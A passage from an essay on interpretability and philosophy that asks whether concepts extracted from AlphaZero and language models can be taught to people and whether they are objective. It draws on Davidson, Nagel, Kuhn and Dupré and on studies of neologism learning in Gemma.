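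Learning this quickly suggests that a concept was within reach. It's weaker evidence that the concept was already shared, because a player who had it should have done well before the lesson, and the grandmasters solved only a quarter of the puzzles then. But they may have missed some through miscalculation, so the low score doesn't rule out prior knowledge.

Quick learning gives little direct support to the claim that a concept is objective, because how briefly a concept can be described in human terms depends on which terms people already have. But human chess terms come from centuries of play, and if many of AlphaZero's concepts are short combinations of them, those terms probably suit the game well. This would be indirect evidence of objectivity, though more for the familiar terms than for the new combinations.

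### Concepts chosen for being teachable

Before showing any concepts to people in the grandmaster study, Schut and colleagues removed 97.6% of the candidates with their teachability filter, which used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. People's success with the concepts that passed is almost no evidence about the rest. Suppose that 24 of 1,000 candidates pass and people can learn 15 of them. The share of all candidates that people can learn could then be anywhere from 1.5%, if they can learn none of the other 976, to 99.1%, if they can learn all of them.

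The search had already favoured simple concepts, because it covered only those that the network represents as a single direction using few activations. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero may represent other concepts in more complicated ways, and that one plan may depend on several concepts at once. Four examples would probably be a poor way to teach these more complicated concepts or combinations.

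Schut and colleagues also selected the learners. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", meaning what a learner can do with help but not alone, and they chose world champions as the people most likely to have AlphaZero's concepts in that zone. This was a sensible way to find out whether anyone could learn the concepts, but it tested only people who had studied chess for most of their lives. A club player might learn nothing from the same puzzles, and Schut and colleagues suggest that other groups may need a different kind of teaching.

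Passing the network test shows that a concept can be transferred from one set of weights to another. But the student had the same architecture as AlphaZero and shared its early training. If a student with a different architecture also learned the concept, that would be better evidence that the concept is objective.

### Why a learner might fail

If a player studies the examples and doesn't improve, the concept isn't necessarily alien. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie classified learning programs by what they can pass on to people. A weak learner only improves its own predictions. According to *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can interpret, and an ultra-strong learner helps people perform better than they would by studying examples alone. By this standard, AlphaZero is a weak learner because researchers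 had to extract its concepts and design the lessons.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites an experiment by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues that shows how much the method of teaching can matter. Participants had to learn a relational concept, one that depends on how things are related, as "grandparent" does. They could not reliably work it out from examples, but when they were given a symbolic definition that a program had learned, they could apply it to new cases.

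Teaching can also fail because the explanations are inadequate. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* describes a study in which people tried to learn a strategy for choosing which information to seek next. They practised on electrical circuits and then had to use the strategy in two other domains with a similar structure. One group studied without explanations, another received explanations that language models had written from a logic program, and a third received short explanations by experts. According to the paper's full title, explanations from language models "do not yet suffice" for teaching the strategy. This result is evidence against the explanations more than against the strategy, since experts understood the strategy well enough to explain it.

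Time and memory can also limit learning. Schut and colleagues think the grandmasters might have gained deeper insights without a time limit, or by trying their own moves against AlphaZero and seeing its replies. A rule with ten exceptions may be too much to remember during a game but easy to apply from a written checklist.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one kind of help at a time and by looking for the same concept in other networks:

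| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The learner does well before any lesson | The concept was already shared |
| The learner fails at first, then succeeds on new cases after a few examples | The concept was within reach |
| Examples fail, but a written definition works | The examples were a poor way to teach it |
| The learner succeeds only with notes or a computer | Human memory is the obstacle |
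| Scores are still rising when the lessons stop | The learner needs more time |
| No help works, but unlike networks form the concept | The concept is objective but beyond human reach |
| No help works, and only one kind of network has the concept | The concept is relative to that kind of network |

Lessons alone cannot show whether a concept is objective but too complicated for people, or a quirk of one network. Failed lessons also cannot completely rule out that a better teacher would succeed.

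### Untranslatable schemes and inconceivable facts

Philosophers debated whether alien ontologies are possible long before anyone tried to extract one from a network. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) criticises the view that people might organise the world in incomparable ways. He identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so two schemes differ if translation between them fails. He first considers whether it could fail completely.

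Anyone who thinks an alien language could be untranslatable has to say what makes the alien activity a language at all. One answer is that it organises the world. Davidson replies that organising means arranging several things, as someone who organises a closet arranges the shoes and shirts in it. An alien language that organised the world would have to pick out familiar kinds of things, and we could then begin to translate it.

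The other answer is that an alien language fits the evidence. Davidson argues that a theory fitting all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He denies that we understand truth apart from translation. His reason comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where "snow is white" translates the German sentence.

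AlphaZero's case is closer to partial failure. Davidson allows that one language may have a simple term with no match in another, but he thinks we can make sense of such gaps only if we can translate most of the rest. AlphaZero and human players share the board, the legal moves and the aim of winning, and they value the pieces similarly. On Davidson's view, a new chess concept would be a local gap of this kind.

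Davidson also argues that no evidence can force us to conclude that someone differs from us in their concepts rather than their beliefs. Suppose a friend calls a ketch a yawl, a similar kind of sailing boat. The friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently. KataGo's errors about circular groups raise the same question. The network may have the human concept of life and a false belief about such groups, or it may have a different concept that usually applies to the same groups as life does. Davidson holds that we can interpret others only by assuming that they are right about most things, but that assumption does not settle which description to prefer.

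This doesn't give the realist a shared ontology. Davidson says that if we can't make sense of two conceptual schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either. He could accept that a grandmaster learned something from AlphaZero, but he would presumably reject both the claim that their ontologies had been alien to each other and the claim that they had been the same all along.

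His argument is also about speakers, and AlphaZero has no language. Researchers can measure its success by whether it wins, without translating anything. So they could find that a feature improves its play before they know what the feature represents, or whether it represents anything people could understand.

Thomas Nagel objects in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's position makes reality depend on what people can think about, which Nagel considers a form of idealism. He gives the example of people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand general relativity even though it would still be true of their world. Similarly, more capable beings might understand things that we cannot. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books makes a similar point using a dog, which cannot understand calculus.

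*Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* defends Davidson by distinguishing what a language can express from what its speakers can conceive. A child may know all the words needed to state a truth and still be unable to grasp it, and the same may apply to adults. Davidson can therefore hold that our language can express every truth while admitting that we cannot grasp some of them. Similarly, standard chess notation can record any line that AlphaZero calculates, but a grandmaster can read every move without seeing why the line works.

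For Nagel, a machine concept that people can learn is one that falls within human limits. Learning it doesn't make it more real or give any reason to think that the concepts people fail to learn are unreal.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, distinguishes learning a concept from translating it. Davidson quotes Kuhn's 1970 claim that words such as "force" and "mass" change how they attach to nature when one theory replaces another, but points out that Kuhn describes the older theories in modern language. In 1983, Kuhn argued that a historian who does this is teaching readers part of an older language, not translating it. For example, chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. No modern term picks out the same things, but students can learn to use the word as those chemists did.

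A grandmaster might similarly learn to use one of AlphaZero's concepts even if no description in ordinary chess terms is equivalent to it. The concept would have been learnable but not already shared. The grandmaster could then classify positions in two ways without being able to reduce either to the other.

In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), the philosopher of biology John Dupré argues that there is more than one right way to divide the world, because it contains many equally real kinds that cut across one another. Botanists long classified garlic and onions in the lily family, for example, while cooks have good reasons to group them differently. On this view, a new concept from AlphaZero could be as real as king safety without replacing it. A concept that only one kind of learner ever forms could be just as real, much as Dennett's real patterns can go unnoticed by some observers. Dupré's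 position therefore gives no reason to expect capable learners to converge on the same concepts.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want people to learn machine concepts in much the way Kuhn describes learning a language. They propose that people and machines develop a common vocabulary of neologisms. If researchers call something in a network "good" or "safe", they may assume that it matches the human concept, and a new word would remind them that it may not. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can name a concept without understanding it.

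They also consider the objection that existing words are enough, since people can combine them to describe anything new. They agree that a description may always be possible but think it could be very long. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe what a house is every time the subject came up.

The length of a description also affects what people can learn. Suppose a concept takes 60 bits to describe in a player's existing terms. Once the player has learned and named it, choosing that name from a vocabulary of 30,000 words takes only about 15 bits, so concepts that build on it also have shorter descriptions. After enough of these steps, a player could learn a concept that would have been hopeless to teach at the start.

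Davidson discusses a similar chain of small steps, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He objects that we couldn't know whether the Saturnians were really translating. People who learn each concept themselves avoid this problem because they don't rely on an interpreter. The problem does arise when people read only a language model's descriptions of a protein network's features.

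So far, researchers have tested the idea of new words on language models, which represent each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add an embedding for a new word, put the word into a request for a certain kind of answer, and adjust only that embedding until the model responds as they want.

In one experiment, researchers had Google's language model Gemma rate its own answers, then trained a new word that could be used in prompts to elicit the kind it rated highly. Requests for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense produced an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. Gemma refused a request for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, and refusals were often the answers it rated lowest. The results show something about Gemma's standard for a good answer, though the difference in ratings is small.

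Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. They trained each word on 2,100 examples, then asked Gemma what the word meant, although its training had included no definitions. To check the replies, they replaced the new word in a request with Gemma's description of it. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples each version closed:

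| Wording of the request | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description, which another model compiled from Gemma's replies | 83% |
| The best single-word synonym that Gemma gave | 39% |
| The first synonym that Gemma gave | 25% |

Long descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, which supports the view that existing vocabulary is enough if people accept the extra length. But the researchers chose these concepts and could already describe them, so this was an easy test for existing vocabulary.

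Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced one-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also gave much shorter answers. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

Anyone can learn from a single sentence that these models treat "lack" as a request to be brief. Two models share the association and people can learn it, but that is a poor reason to call it objective. The models more likely share it because their training had something in common. Other synonyms, such as Gemma's "exact" and "precise", may come from the method itself, because the new word for short answers began with the embedding of "accurate".

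Another test used a machine-defined concept: answers that Gemini rated as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time when the request used a new word for the concept, compared with 28% when it included five examples instead. A learner can therefore fail to pick up a concept from a few examples and still learn it from many. But the learner here was Gemma, and neither paper on new words tests whether people can learn a machine concept this way.

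### Prediction as a test of understanding

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that people learn machine concepts through conversation. The model would track what a person knows, adapt its explanations and quiz the person to find gaps. They imagine a version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that gives a new chess concept a made-up name and designs puzzles for a particular player. Dharna and colleagues note that some models can already explain their reasoning in English.

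To find out whether the person has learned the concept, Kim and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about new examples. Let f be the function that gives the machine concept's true value c for an input x. The learner sees x and makes a guess ĉ, and the researcher compares it with

c = f(x)

If researchers cannot calculate f, they would have to measure the learner's success at some task instead, such as a chess player's rating.

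The grandmaster study tested whether players found AlphaZero's moves, so it measured calculation as well as understanding of a concept. In a prediction test, a player could instead see two continuations and judge which one expresses the concept more strongly. The player could answer correctly without finding the best move. Asking more questions would also be practical. Someone guessing would get 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2% of the time, so 20 questions could give a fairly clear result for one player and one concept.

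The choice of examples matters because two different concepts may give the same result in most cases. Someone who judged Go groups by the human concept of life would predict KataGo's evaluations very well in ordinary positions but fail on circular groups. A good test would therefore include cases where the network's concept and the nearest human one give different results.

Players who have learned to beat KataGo with circular groups would probably pass such a test, because they can predict when the network will treat a doomed group as safe. They have learned at least part of KataGo's way of judging groups, although the rules of Go show that it is wrong. A person can therefore learn a machine's concept without adopting it, and the fact that people can learn it does not make it objective.

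Kim and colleagues report no results with human learners, and their example conversations are hypothetical. They point out that models often can't explain why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can use grammar without being able to state its rules. Conversations also vary from one learner to another, which makes experiments expensive and hard to repeat. They suggest using language models in place of human learners while developing the method. This would be faster, but it would again select concepts that another network can learn. Only tests with people could show whether humans can learn them too.
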